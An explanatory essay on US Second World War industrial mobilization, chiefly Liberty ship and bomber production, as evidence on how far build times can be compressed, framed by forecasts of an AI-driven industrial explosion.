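# Wartime industrial mobilization as evidence on how far build times can be compressed

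## Why look to the Second World War for evidence on build times?

Industrial mobilization means converting a peacetime economy to make weapons, ships and military supplies. The United States did this on a larger scale than any other country in the Second World War. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) puts American munitions output at about $500 million a month in 1940 and more than $5 billion a month in 1944. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* notes that, at the peak, the country was producing nearly as much as all its allies and enemies combined. Some products were also built much faster. Shipyards cut the time to build a standard cargo ship from about eight months to about one.

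Eighty years later, that record has become evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect that if AI and robots could do nearly all human work, industry could double in size in roughly a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) and a separate 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, both give similar figures. The common objection is that factories, power plants and their machinery take years to build, whoever is in charge. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* applies this objection to AI itself, since further growth depends on data centers and chip plants that take several years to complete.

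People who doubt the objection often cite the war. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd suggests that car factories could convert to making robots and reach a billion a year in perhaps under five years. As precedent, he cites wartime carmakers, which switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". A commenter on the piece agreed that "WW2 seems like the right comparison" for a conversion run by people alone.

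Both sides can cite the phrase "a matter of years", because the carmakers did switch to war production but took years to do it. Whether the war supports forecasts of fast building depends on which times fell, and on whether they fell because of better management or because of more steel, machines and floor space.

### The American mobilization in outline

American war production began with foreign money. In 1938 British and French aircraft purchases were five times US orders, and the Allies were willing to pay for new American engine factories, according to *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025). That November President Franklin Roosevelt told his advisers that he wanted a large build-up of the Army's air arm. He could do little openly because Congress and most of the public opposed involvement in another European war, according to *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (Correll 2013). The Neutrality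 Act of 1939 allowed countries at war to buy American arms if they paid cash and carried the goods away in their own ships.

The German offensive in western Europe led Roosevelt to call for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940. Many people thought the number absurd, but in 1944 the industry delivered 96,359. Accounts differ on the period the target covered. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) gives it as 50,000 over the whole war, while Hacker and Correll both give it as a yearly figure. The yearly figure fits better with the War Production Board's description of a request for "facilities to produce 50,000 planes", which the Board compared with a single year's output.

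In June 1940 the Army adopted a $6 billion munitions program, meant to equip 1.2 million men and to build factories that could supply 4 million. The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 then let the government send weapons to the Allies without immediate payment, which raised demand again and made American and Allied forces compete for the same output. By that autumn Army planners and government economists had worked out what it would take to defeat Germany, Italy and Japan. They expected this "Victory Program" to cost $150 billion and to be complete in the spring of 1944.

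Measuring build times from the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, would make them look too short, because a good part of the 1942 surge in munitions output came from plants ordered in 1940 or 1941. Hacker reports that contractors had already finished 57 percent of the War Department's new plant construction by the time the United States entered the war. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, ran statistical tests for changes of trend in the monthly figures and found an upward break in January 1942 in every category of munitions except combat and motor vehicles. They point out that the government could take trucks straight from civilian production lines, without waiting for new plants.

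In January 1942 the government ordered carmakers to stop building passenger cars for the rest of the war. Output of most munitions peaked in late 1943, about three and a half years after the 50,000-plane speech. Prewar planners had expected the whole mobilization to take eighteen months. Aircraft output peaked in March 1944 and ammunition output in January 1945.

The cutbacks began before production had passed its peak. In December 1943 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Review of Business Conditions* (1943) reported that the War Production Board had lowered its estimate of munitions spending for 1944 from $82.4 billion to $76.7 billion. Munitions output still rose from $56.4 billion in 1943 to $61.3 billion in 1944, at constant prices, because output climbed during 1943 and stayed near its peak in 1944. These Board figures do not support Correll's statement that war production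 declined sharply in 1944. The munitions goal did fall during the year, from $68.6 billion in January to $62.1 billion in December, partly because the forces lost fewer aircraft than they had expected. The Board closed in November 1945, and the Civilian Production Administration took over its functions (Purcell 2021).

### Who did what

No single office ran the program. Roosevelt set up an advisory commission in May 1940, the Office of Production Management in January 1941 and a separate allocation board that August, but gave none of them full authority. Gropman counts nearly four years, from August 1939 to May 1943, before the final supervising agency was in place. Three bodies matter most for the evidence on build times.

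Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 and put Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, in charge. The Board settled competing claims by the armed services and other users on scarce materials, components and factory space. It also supervised the production of those materials and components and looked after essential civilian needs. It left the buying of ships and weapons to the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission and the Treasury.

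The Maritime Commission was responsible for merchant shipping. It ordered cargo vessels from shipyards, including the Liberty ship, a plain freighter of standard design. It also ordered some military types. In 1944 the yards delivered almost 16.5 million tons of shipping under its program.

The Army Air Forces bought the Army's aircraft, while the Navy bought its own. Officers at Wright Field in Ohio checked each factory's monthly progress against its schedule. Because aircraft had such priority, a special office in nearby Dayton procured airframes, engines and propellers separately from the Army's general supply program. The office dealt directly with the manufacturers and the Board.

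### Four measures and two kinds of delay

Claims that the war "sped up production" can refer to at least four different quantities. *Build time* is the calendar time from the start of work on one unit to its delivery. If a firm that builds identical houses breaks ground on one in March and hands over the keys in September, its build time is six months. For a ship, build time starts when the keel, the first piece of the hull, is laid. *Labor hours per unit* is the total time all workers spend on one unit, which for this firm is 3,000 hours per house. *Output rate* is the number of units finished in a given period. The firm works on twelve houses at once and finishes two a month. *Ramp time* is the calendar time from the decision to produce until a plant or a whole program reaches its planned output rate. The firm took fifteen months to reach two houses a month because it had to buy land and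 hire crews.

A second site of the same size would double the firm's output rate, but each home would take just as long to build. Readers could not learn the build time from a newspaper report that gave only the doubled output. Much of what people say about the war likewise describes how much was produced, not how long each item took to build.

The other distinction is between two kinds of delay. *Organizational delay* is time lost to decisions, design, contracting, scheduling, training or waiting, as when a house goes without a roof for a week because nobody told the roofers to come. *Physical delay* is time set by a material process, a season, or the making of a machine that the job needs, as when builders have to wait for concrete to harden before it can carry a wall.

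Management changes what people do and in what order they do it. It can eliminate the lost week, since nothing about roofing required it. A good site manager will also pour the foundation early and find the crew other work while the concrete hardens, which may keep the hardening from delaying the house. But the concrete will take just as long to harden unless someone changes the cement or brings in heating equipment, which requires technology and capital. The longest chain of physical steps that must follow one another therefore limits how much time better management can save. A very capable manager would get closer to that limit than an ordinary one.

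The war provides many examples of organizational delay. Hacker writes that after the speech of May 1940, industrial planners could not start expanding aircraft capacity until the War Department decided how many planes it wanted of each type and model. The acting head of Army ordnance complained that his program had changed at least seven times in fifteen months for most items. The priority rating system required manufacturers to fill the most urgent orders first, but officials had every reason to give the top rating, A-1, to each contract they handled, and contractors passed it on to their suppliers. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, an A-1 rating soon became little more than a "hunting license" for materials.

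Other waits had a larger physical part. Shell-loading plants had to be built before they could produce anything, and the average one took nine months to construct, with ample money and the Army pressing for speed. Some of the usual construction time must still have been compressible, because no British ordnance plant had gone up in less than a year. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, sorts the obstacles that the car industry met into a lack of government authority over firms, a lack of suitable plant and tooling, and the complexity and constant redesign of military equipment. Weak authority is an organizational obstacle, while a lack of machine tools is a physical one until the tools are made. Redesign is both, because the delay comes partly from generals changing their minds and partly from cutting new dies.

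Historians disagree about which kind of delay caused the slow start of 1940 to 1942. The usual explanation is that weak agencies and the priority system held production back, and that it recovered because of the Controlled Materials Plan, the Board's scheme for rationing steel, copper and aluminum. Landon-Lane and Rockoff object that the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime maximum. They suggest that the early lag may have been "the inevitable result of time-to-build", the time between deciding on an investment, such as a new factory, and putting it to productive use.

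Their dates are hard to reconcile with the usual story about the plan, but they give less support to the claim that the lag was "inevitable". A factory can open late because its machine tools took a year to make or because the Army took six months to choose a design, and monthly totals of munitions look the same either way. The difference matters for the argument about AI, because a better director could have removed most of the early lag if confusion was the main cause, but much less if the main cause was the time needed to make plant and machines. Separating the two causes takes evidence from individual yards and factories.

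### What makes the war good evidence

Evidence of that kind is unusually plentiful for these years. To begin with, demand was urgent. Ilzetzki puts government purchases at 9 percent of gross domestic product when the war began and 44 percent in 1945. In an ordinary boom, owners may open a plant late because they doubt that the orders will last. Wartime firms had far less reason to wait, at least after Pearl Harbor, so their delays are more likely to reflect real constraints.

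The products were also standard or nearly standard. Comparing build times makes little sense if the product keeps changing. Before the war, manufacturers built most aircraft to each buyer's detailed specifications. To allow mass production, the Army Air Forces and the Board agreed to accept standard models, which separate modification centers then altered for particular uses. An analyst can therefore compare the hours spent building one model at one plant from month to month with some confidence that the planes were alike.

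The government also collected detailed records of wartime production. Every aircraft manufacturer had to send Wright Field a monthly report in a uniform format, and the government audited manufacturers often because most contracts reimbursed their costs. Each report gave the direct labor hours in the last plane delivered that month, including hours that other firms had worked on its sub-assemblies. Ilzetzki's data from these reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. The measure leaves out supervisors and other indirect workers, and the last plane of the month may not be typical. Ilzetzki checked it against a cruder measure, total payroll hours divided by planes delivered, and found that the two move closely together. The Maritime Commission recorded costs and labor hours for every ship in its program.

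Physical counts like these are better evidence than dollar totals because a day or an hour of work meant the same in 1944 as in 1941. Landon-Lane and Rockoff warn that under contracts that paid a firm's costs plus a fee, the delivery price of a tank or a bomber is a doubtful guide to what it took to make.

This evidence calls for caution because the United States mobilized under favorable conditions. As Hacker sets out, it had years to mobilize before its costliest campaigns, a homeland mostly safe from attack, ample raw materials and the world's largest reserve of factories that could be converted to war production. It also had a political consensus that Rockoff (2016) considers unique to the war.

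## How do labor hours, build time and output differ, and what makes a delay physical?

A ship takes fewer days to build if it needs less work, or if more of the work gets done each day. An identity connects the two:

*build time = labor hours per ship ÷ labor hours applied per day*

The identity shows how much of the time saved came from less work and how much from doing more work per day. It holds by definition, so it cannot explain why a yard became faster. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) gives the labor hours and days for the first and last Liberty ships at the four largest yards. Dividing hours by days gives the labor hours applied per day.

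| Yard | Labor hours, first and last ship | Days, first and last ship | Hours applied per day | Fall in labor hours | Rise in hours per day | Fall in build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735,000 → 475,000 | 273 → 48 | 6,400 → 9,900 | 3.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 1,164,000 → 352,000 | 159 → 27 | 7,300 → 13,000 | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.9-fold |
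| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 1,199,000 → 465,000 | 244 → 40 | 4,900 → 11,600 | 2.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 6.1-fold |
| Oregon, Portland | 1,058,000 → 530,000 | 253 → 25 | 4,200 → 21,200 | 2.0-fold | 5.1-fold | 10.1-fold |

In each row, the factor by which labor hours fell times the factor by which hours per day rose equals the factor by which build time fell, apart from rounding. Calship became faster mostly because its ships needed less work. At Oregon, labor hours only halved, but the yard put in five times as many each day. On a logarithmic scale, which turns factors that multiply into shares that add up, lower labor hours account for about three-quarters of Calship's saving in time and less than a third of Oregon's. Oregon had the largest fall in build time but the smallest fall in labor hours, so build time alone doesn't show how much less work a ship needed.

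These figures are for single ships, and Oregon's last ship was untypical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945) gives average hours for each group of ten ships, without naming the yards. Its "yard C" delivered 330 Liberty ships, the same number as Oregon in Thompson's table, so it was probably Oregon. Yard C's average fell by two-thirds, from 899,000 hours per ship for its first ten ships to 300,000 for ships 281 to 290. It then rose to 464,000 for the last ten, at a time when yards were changing over to other types of ship.

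The Bureau's averages also show that build times fell at first mainly because yards applied more labor per day, and later mainly because each ship needed less labor. At the nine yards that built 100 or more Liberty ships, the first ten ships took an average of 205 days and 1,067,000 labor hours each, and the fifth ten took 59 days and 663,000 hours. Over that stretch, the hours applied per day more than doubled, from about 5,200 to 11,200. By the twentieth group of ten, which only four yards had reached, a ship took 32 days and 396,000 hours, or about 12,400 hours a day, only slightly more than for the fifth group.

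All these daily figures overstate the hours applied per day, because build time starts at keel laying but the labor hours include work that crews did earlier. Some yards assembled entire deckhouses before laying the keel. Moving work ahead of the keel date shortens the measured build time even if the ship takes just as long from the first cut plate to delivery.

### How output depends on the number of units in progress

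A yard's output also depends on how many ships it builds at once. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, set out the general rule, which for a factory reads:

*units in progress = output rate × build time*

One of their examples is a chip plant that starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 in process on average. A wafer therefore spends an average of 45 days in the plant, and the manager can calculate this without tracking individual wafers.

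To see why the law holds, suppose someone counts the ships in a yard every day for a year and adds up the counts. Each ship is counted once for every day it spends there, so the total equals the number of ships times their average build time. Dividing both by the number of days in the year gives the law. The ships need not leave in the order they arrived, or at even intervals. But everything that enters must eventually leave, and in a plant that is never empty, the number of units in progress and their average age must be about the same at the end of the period as at the start. A new yard fails this condition because it fills up with hulls and delivers nothing for its first few months. The law therefore works better for a plant at a settled rate than for one still ramping up.

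Thompson identifies the main limits on a shipyard's output as the number of ways, the berths where crews assemble the hulls, and the time each ship spends on them. If a yard refills its ways promptly, the law becomes:

*launches per day = ways ÷ days on the ways*

Liberty yards typically laid a new keel within 24 hours of a launch, so the formula is a fair approximation. A hypothetical yard with 16 ways, where each hull spends 32 days on the ways, launches one ship every two days. If better methods cut that time to 16 days, the yard launches one ship a day from the same ways. Building 16 more ways would also give one launch a day, but each ship would still spend 32 days on the ways.

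A launched ship still needs painting, joinery and electrical work at the outfitting docks. If this takes 12 days, the original build time is 44 days and the yard has 22 ships in progress, with 16 on the ways and six at the docks.

By the same arithmetic, a factory can deliver a bomber every hour even though each one takes weeks to build. If each bomber spends three weeks in a plant that runs around the clock and finishes one an hour, the plant has 504 bombers in progress at once.

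Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber, came within a factor of two of that rate. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* (1999) reports a peak of 362 aircraft in March 1944, or about one every two hours. The plant had been equipped to build 75 a month and had no spare floor space for more aircraft, so output could keep rising only if each aircraft left sooner. Throughput time, the time an aircraft spent in the building, fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.88 months in 1943 and an average of 0.48 months, roughly two weeks, in 1944. By Little's law, some 170 bombers were in progress at the peak.

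The size of the improvement at this plant depends heavily on the measure used. Monthly output rose 72-fold between September 1941 and its peak. Labor hours per airframe fell about ninefold, from 142,837 to 15,316, by August 1944. Throughput time fell about threefold between late 1942 and 1944.

### Why extra workers stop helping

A manager cannot halve every build time by doubling the workforce, even though the identity alone suggests it, mainly because some tasks cannot start until others have finished. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) gave planners a method for scheduling such sequences. The planner lists every task, how long it takes and what must come before it, then works out the earliest and latest time each can happen without delaying the whole project. The tasks that cannot be delayed without delaying the project form the critical path. In *The origins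 of CPM*, Kelley and Walker date the method's development to 1956–1959, so wartime planners did not have it in this form, though their projects still had critical paths.

Consider a firm that wants to open a small machine shop with one heavy press.

| Task | Must follow | Weeks | Weeks it can slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the plans | nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Lay the foundation | plans | 5 | 7 |
| Put up the building | foundation | 8 | 7 |
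| Obtain the press | plans | 20 | 0 |
| Train the operators | plans | 6 | 14 |
| Install and test the press | building, press and operators | 3 | 0 |

The tasks add up to 46 weeks, but the shop opens after 27 because several of them run at the same time. The critical path goes through the plans, the press and its installation. The foundation and the building share seven weeks of slack, so if the foundation finishes seven weeks late, the building has none left.

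"Crashing" a task means paying to finish it sooner. In Kelley and Walker's model, every task has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, which is the shortest possible. Between the two, shortening the task raises its cost. They usually drew this increase as a straight line because they lacked better data. *Non-linear time-cost trade-off models of activity crashing* criticizes this simplification in their model and in almost all later ones.

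If the firm pays its builders to finish in five weeks instead of eight, the shop still opens in week 27. Paying the press maker for overtime brings the opening forward until the press takes only 13 weeks. The building and the press are then ready on the same day, and the shop opens in week 20. Speeding up the press alone beyond that doesn't help. To open any sooner, the firm must either shorten the plans or the installation, which lie on both paths, or pay to speed up both the press and the building work, which costs more per week saved than speeding up the press alone did.

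Adding workers to a single task can also stop helping. Kelley and Walker mention a job to which a planner might assign ten men although only five have room to work. Splitting the job can raise that limit. As output grew, Boeing divided the B-17 into more and smaller subassemblies, which, Mishina explains, let more people work on one aircraft at once without getting in each other's way. The foundation work is harder to split because its five weeks include time for the concrete to harden.

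### A test for organizational and physical delay

The twenty-week wait for the press may be only partly physical. Suppose the maker needs twelve weeks to cast, machine and assemble it, and the order spends the first eight weeks behind other customers' orders. Two steps could then shorten the schedule without changing how the press is made. A priority rating that moves the firm to the front of the queue would remove the eight weeks, and the shop would open in week 20, with the building now on the critical path. Without the rating, the firm could still open in week 24 by ordering the press in week one, as soon as its engineers know the size they need.

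A delay is organizational if better planning, parallel work or higher priority can shorten it without changing the process. It is physical if shortening it requires changing the process or adding equipment, such as a larger crane.

The test can classify the same delay differently for a single project and for a whole war program. A priority rating that moves one firm up the queue moves others down. If every customer's order is urgent, as happened when officials gave most contracts the top rating, the queue lasts until the press maker expands or demand falls. The eight-week wait is then an organizational delay for the machine shop but a physical one for the program.

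Some wartime delays were clearly organizational. Executives at other heavy-bomber plants found in 1943 that handling took up more than 70 percent of throughput time, and that some parts traveled over a mile between two stations fifty feet apart. According to Mishina, they responded by rerouting parts and abolishing the central stockroom. This reduced the time parts spent in transit, but not the time it took to drive a rivet.

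Other cases are mixed. By January 1942 the South Portland yard in Maine had received five of its seven planned cranes, and only three worked. Thompson quotes a complaint from the yard that it could not preassemble as much as it wanted, partly because cranes did not reach much of the area. The delay from the two missing cranes was at least partly physical, because someone still had to make or deliver them. The two idle cranes may have lacked a part or only a crew to set them up, and the result of the test depends on which.

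Better organization should matter most where people set the pace of work. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, observed that labor hours fall faster with experience in work paced by people than in work paced by machines, and that assembly made up three-quarters of the direct labor in an airframe. This evidence concerns labor hours, not calendar time, but it suggests that an aircraft plant had more to gain from better organization than a process whose pace depends on a furnace or a chemical reaction.

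A falling build time is not enough on its own to apply the test, because better planning and better equipment can both shorten it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin that treated the days from keel to delivery as a good indication of "sequence planning" also credits some of the best yards with 80-ton crane lifts, compared with the usual 20 tons. Cranes of that size change the process, so part of the fall came from equipment rather than organization.

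### Where wartime statistics mislead

Labor hours per unit depend on whose hours are counted. Suppose a bomber needs 50,000 hours and the plant subcontracts 28 percent of the work, the share Boeing had reached with its first mass-produced B-17. The plant's own payroll would show 36,000 hours, even though the bomber still took 50,000. Mishina's figures and the Wright Field reports both include subcontractors' hours. Ilzetzki found that plants already running near capacity moved about 10 percent of their hours to feeder plants within six months of a jump in orders, so figures that left out subcontractors would overstate the gains most at plants under pressure.

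Timing also distorts the figures. Dividing a month's labor hours by that month's deliveries works only if the plant is in a steady state. At the start of a production run, a full workforce is building aircraft that will be delivered in later months, so each delivery seems to take far more labor than it did. Near the end, the plant delivers aircraft that were mostly built in earlier months, and productivity seems to rise sharply.

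Boeing's 15,316 hours covered only the airframe, because the government supplied the engines and armament. Aircraft and ships also often needed more work after delivery. Standard aircraft models went on to modification centers, so an aircraft could be officially delivered well before it was ready for combat. The government likewise converted many finished Liberty ships to other uses, such as carrying troops.

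Record times are a poor guide to ordinary ones. The Richmond yard once built a Liberty ship in seven days, which Thompson calls a publicity stunt. The yard's next fastest took 25 days. The Bureau gives 21 days as the shortest time at any yard, so it apparently excluded the stunt, and its average for 2,404 ships is 62 days. The seven-day ship is still useful evidence on physical delay, because it shows that everything that had to happen in sequence after keel laying could fit into a week, given enough preparation and priority over the yard's other hulls.

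The choice of output unit can matter even more. Between early 1942 and the peak, labor hours and floor space in the aircraft industry both grew to about 2.5 times their starting level, while the number of aircraft produced grew to 3.5 times. Ilzetzki estimates that total factor productivity, or output relative to combined labor and capital, rose about 35 percent when output is measured by the number of aircraft. Measured by aircraft weight, it rose about 250 percent, because the industry had moved toward much larger planes. A count understates the gain because it treats a trainer and a four-engine bomber as equal. Weight may overstate it if large planes take fewer hours per pound than small ones.

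The trend in merchant shipping output also depends on the measure used. Between 1943 and 1944, deliveries rose slightly by the weight of the ships themselves but fell from 19.3 million to 16.4 million tons by deadweight, which measures how much a ship can carry. The two measures diverged because more than a fifth of the 1944 deadweight total consisted of military types that carry little for their size.

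Finally, some of the numbers are wrong. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), in their *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"*, describe an Army Air Forces table in which the labor per pound of B-24 bomber at San Diego drops from 0.84 hours to 0.07 in one month, then rises to 0.67 in the next. They read the 0.07 as a misprint for 0.77. Thompson's table lists 284 Liberty ships for Bethlehem-Fairfield, while the largest yard in the Bureau's figures, which matches it in other respects, has 384. Thompson gives Oregon's lowest labor hours on any ship as 294,000, and the Bureau gives 219,000.

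## How did Liberty ships go from eight months to about one?

The eight-month figure comes from new yards building their first ships. *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf 1990) reports that Liberty ships delivered in January 1942 had taken an average of 241 days. The average fell to 122 days in June and 55 in December of that year, then to a low of 42 days in December 1943. Only the best yards got down to about a month.

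Planners expected a yard's first ships to take longer than later ones. In November 1940 Admiral Emory Land, chairman of the Maritime Commission, estimated that the first ship of such a simple type would take 11 months, and that 27 slipways would then deliver 100 ships a year. At that rate each hull could spend about 99 days on the slipway. By March 1943 Calship, the big Los Angeles yard, needed only 26 days. Planners therefore foresaw a good part of the fall from eight months, but not its full extent.

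### From steel plate to finished ship

SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships* puts the steel in a Liberty ship's hull at 3,425 tons, most of it plate. The steel came in on the inland side of the yard and moved toward the water as crews worked on it. Other parts came from 500 plants in 32 states. The Commission bought them centrally and sent them to the yards that needed them most. It could do this because a winch or beam made for one ship fitted all the others.

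Late parts were a constant threat. Henry Kaiser, the dam builder whose companies ran the Richmond and Oregon yards, employed "expediters" to visit suppliers and find out why orders were late. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* describes a crane maker that had all its materials but no floor space. An expediter rented a lot and found workers to assemble the cranes outdoors. That removed an organizational delay, but there is no record of how many days such work saved per ship. Much of the saving would have come before the keel was laid, which is when the count of build days began.

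The Commission avoided one physical delay by accepting a worse ship. It would have preferred turbine engines, but these needed precision-cut gears, and the machines that cut them were scarce. The Liberty ship therefore used an old-fashioned piston steam engine and had a top speed of about 11 knots, compared with 17 for the later, turbine-powered Victory ship.

In the yard's shops, workers cut the plates with torches and welded them into sections. Land had called this kind of building "a contracting assembly proposition more than a shipbuilding proposition". On the ground, many crews could work at once without crowding into the hull, and they could turn a section over so that the seam lay flat. Flat seams take far less skill to weld than vertical or overhead ones, and beginners could learn the work in months. Clay Bedford, who managed the Richmond yards, recalled that perhaps 18 to 20 of his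 96,000 workers were experienced shipfitters.

The yards prefabricated more of each ship as they grew. By late 1942 Richmond was building deckhouses, the three-story crew quarters, on a moving assembly line. Pipefitters there assembled the engine-room piping around a full-size wooden dummy of the engine, far from any hull.

Cranes limited how large a section could be. Yards in the First World War could lift only a few tons at a time, so workers had to do much of the work inside the hull. Kaiser sent Richmond the cranes that had poured concrete at Grand Coulee Dam, and two of them together could lift a 72-ton piece of deckhouse. Thompson records that the Commission did not approve the money for Calship's larger cranes until June 1942, when the yard had already laid fifty keels.

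Crews set down the bottom sections on the slipway, then the engine, bulkheads, sides and decks, and welded them together. After the launch, the ship went to an outfitting dock, and a Commission representative took delivery the day work there ended.

Shipbuilding History's *California Shipbuilding* lists dates for each ship, so these last two stages can be timed at Calship. The table gives averages for groups of eight hulls.

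| Calship hulls | Keels laid | Days on the ways | Days afloat before delivery | Build time in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | May–July 1941 | 163 | 112 | 275 |
| 21–28 | January–March 1942 | 77 | 35 | 112 |
| 51–58 | June–July 1942 | 41 | 19 | 61 |
| 101–108 | October–November 1942 | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| 163–170 | March 1943 | 26 | 13 | 39 |

Of the 236 days saved, 137 came from time on the ways and 99 from outfitting. The division is rough, because a yard can launch a half-finished hull and complete it afloat. Calship launched its first ship after 126 days on the ways, during the nationwide launchings for "Liberty Fleet Day" in September 1941. The ship then spent 147 days in the water. The seventh ship spent 189 days on the ways and 86 in the water, but its total build time was only two days longer. The dates also don't show how much of the saving on the ways came from bigger cranes, prefabrication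 or less waiting.

More than two-thirds of the reduction in build time had happened by hulls 21 to 28. Calship began the first of these eight months after its first ship. Explaining the reduction therefore mostly means explaining why the earliest ships took so long.

### Why the first ships were slow

Established shipyards were full of warship orders, so the Liberty program needed new yards, and it started building ships in them before the yards were finished. Calship broke ground in January 1941 and laid its first keel in May, while much of the yard was still under construction. In January 1942, after Calship had laid nineteen keels, the Commission approved another $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment there.

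Calship started its first ship before its yard was complete, so the 273 days from keel to delivery partly reflect the time spent building the yard. Waiting for a complete yard would have shortened the build time, but the Commission might well have received the ship later. The ship was 45 days ahead of schedule, according to the Online Archive of California.

Vice Admiral Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, testified that a new yard took about a year to get "really producing". Calship's record fits this if the year is counted from the laying of its first keel. It delivered its first ship in February 1942, thirteen months after breaking ground, and 15 ships in June. The June total was unusually high because the yard finished a backlog of ships at its outfitting docks, and deliveries fell to ten in July.

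The South Portland yard in Maine got its first contract in April 1941, according to a list of contracts held at West Virginia University, and laid its first Liberty ship keel that September. About four months later, in January 1942, it had only three working cranes, so its crews had to do more of the assembly on the ways.

Yards that opened a year later were just as slow at first, even though others had by then worked out the methods. Four yards in Georgia and Florida laid their first keels between May and August 1942. The Bureau of Labor Statistics identifies yards only by letter, but matching its delivery totals with Bourneuf's list of yards suggests that these four yards' first ships took 238 to 306 days. Knowing how to build a Liberty ship in two months evidently did not help much at yards that lacked the equipment and trained people.

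The nine largest builders averaged 205 days for their first ten Liberty ships, but some yards started much faster. Richmond No. 1 had already built 30 similar ships for Britain when it laid its first Liberty keel in May 1942, and it finished that ship in 98 days. Its facilities were complete and its workforce was practiced, so its record cannot show which mattered more. Marinship, a new yard near San Francisco, laid its first keel in June 1942 and took 127 days to build its first ship. Kaiser's new yard at Vancouver, Washington, across the river from Portland, averaged 80 days for the only ten Liberty ships it built.

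Kaiser could staff Vancouver with managers from his Portland yard, which suggests that part of the usual slow start was organizational. The evidence is thin, because Vancouver did not deliver eight of its ten ships until 1943 and may have had better equipment than the yards of 1941. Still, these cases are evidence against eight months being a physical minimum for a new yard's first ship.

### The *Robert E. Peary*

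The most famous Liberty ship resulted from a contest between two Kaiser yards, Oregon and Richmond. In September 1942 the Oregon yard launched a ship ten days after laying its keel, with President Roosevelt watching. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Record Shipbuilding* (1942) reported that delivery was due on the fourteenth day, against a previous Kaiser record of 29 days. Workers at Oregon wrote to friends at Richmond asking why they were so slow.

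Bedford came across a prefabricated bulkhead that did not belong in Richmond's Yard No. 2, and so learned by accident that the workers had begun preparing to beat Oregon. He got official permission for an attempt on Hull 440, the *Robert E. Peary*, and workers sent in hundreds of suggestions.

To prepare, the crews mostly moved work off the ways, the sloped platforms where the hull was put together. A Liberty ship had about 250,000 parts, which the crews combined into 97 sections. They finished 152,000 feet of welding on the assembly floors before the keel was laid and left 57,800 feet for the ways. They also drove nearly 80 percent of the rivets in advance. One bottom section weighed 110 tons. The main deckhouse already had its clocks, mirrors, coat hangers and inkwells inside.

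Work on the ways began at midnight at the end of Saturday, November 7. By two in the morning the bottom of the hull was nearly complete, and by eight the engine was in place. After 24 hours, nearly 1,500 tons of steel, almost half the ship's total, stood on the ways. After two days the hull was complete up to the upper deck. The superstructure went on during the third day, and painters and electricians spent the fourth finishing details. Cranes lifted a section into place every 69 minutes on average.

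The ship was launched on Thursday afternoon, 4 days and 15 hours after the start. It was delivered 7 days, 14 hours and 32 minutes after keel laying, according to *Liberty Ship Robert E Peary being launched* (Rickard, 2025). Liberty ships delivered that month took an average of 56 days, and those Calship was then starting would spend about 32 days on the ways.

Crews had done more than half of the fabrication before timing began, so the record shows how quickly a yard could assemble and launch a hull rather than build a whole ship.

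A yard also could not have worked this way all the time. Richmond No. 2 had 12 ways. Launching a ship from each one every 4 days and 15 hours would have produced about 2.6 ships a day and required nearly 9,000 tons of hull steel and two or three 135-ton engines daily. That is two-thirds of the daily amount all the Liberty yards together needed in May 1943, their busiest month. American mills already could not make plate as fast as the yards could use it, and Kaiser was building his own steel mill in California.

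In 1943 Richmond No. 2 delivered about one ship every two days. With steel and engines for only that many, the yard would have left most of its ways empty if it had finished each hull in under five days. It could have managed with three ways instead of twelve, but it would not have delivered more ships. It would also have needed the space, cranes and crews to prefabricate every hull as thoroughly as the *Peary*.

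*Invention & Technology* credits the attempt with lasting benefits. Even with the preparation included, the *Peary* took thousands fewer labor hours than earlier ships, and later ships spent almost a quarter less time on the ways on average. The second gain may have had little to do with the *Peary*, since time on the ways also fell by almost a fifth over the next four months at Calship, which made no such attempt. The last Liberty ship from Richmond, delivered in July 1944, spent 18 days on the ways and 13 being fitted out, according to WW2DB. Even after twenty more months of practice, the yard took about four times as long to build this ordinary ship as it had to build the *Peary*.

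### Broken hulls

In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new tanker from another Kaiser yard in Portland, cracked almost in two while tied up at its dock in calm water. Liberty ships had similar failures at sea. On one crossing the North Atlantic in March 1944, the crew heard a loud bang and two smaller ones before the front of the ship broke off and floated away.

The Secretary of the Navy set up a board of investigation in 1944. According to Bourneuf, the board found fractures in 432 of 2,993 welded merchant ships, or about one in seven. Most of the ships it counted were Liberties. Most of these fractures were less serious, but in 95 ships they reached the main structure of the hull. In 20 ships the deck that carries most of the load broke all the way across, and five of these ships split in two. Structural failure sank few Liberty ships compared with other causes. A House subcommittee reported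 in June 1944 that it had sunk 5 of 2,570, while Bourneuf puts wartime losses of Liberty ships from all causes at 196.

Many people blamed welding for the fractures. They thought that the hot metal left stresses in the hull as it cooled, and that these later tore the ship apart. The board did find poor welds, and seams welded in an order that left such stresses behind. Welding also made any crack more dangerous. A crack in a riveted hull stops at the edge of its plate and has to start again in the next one, but a welded hull is in effect a single piece of steel, so a crack can run through the seams.

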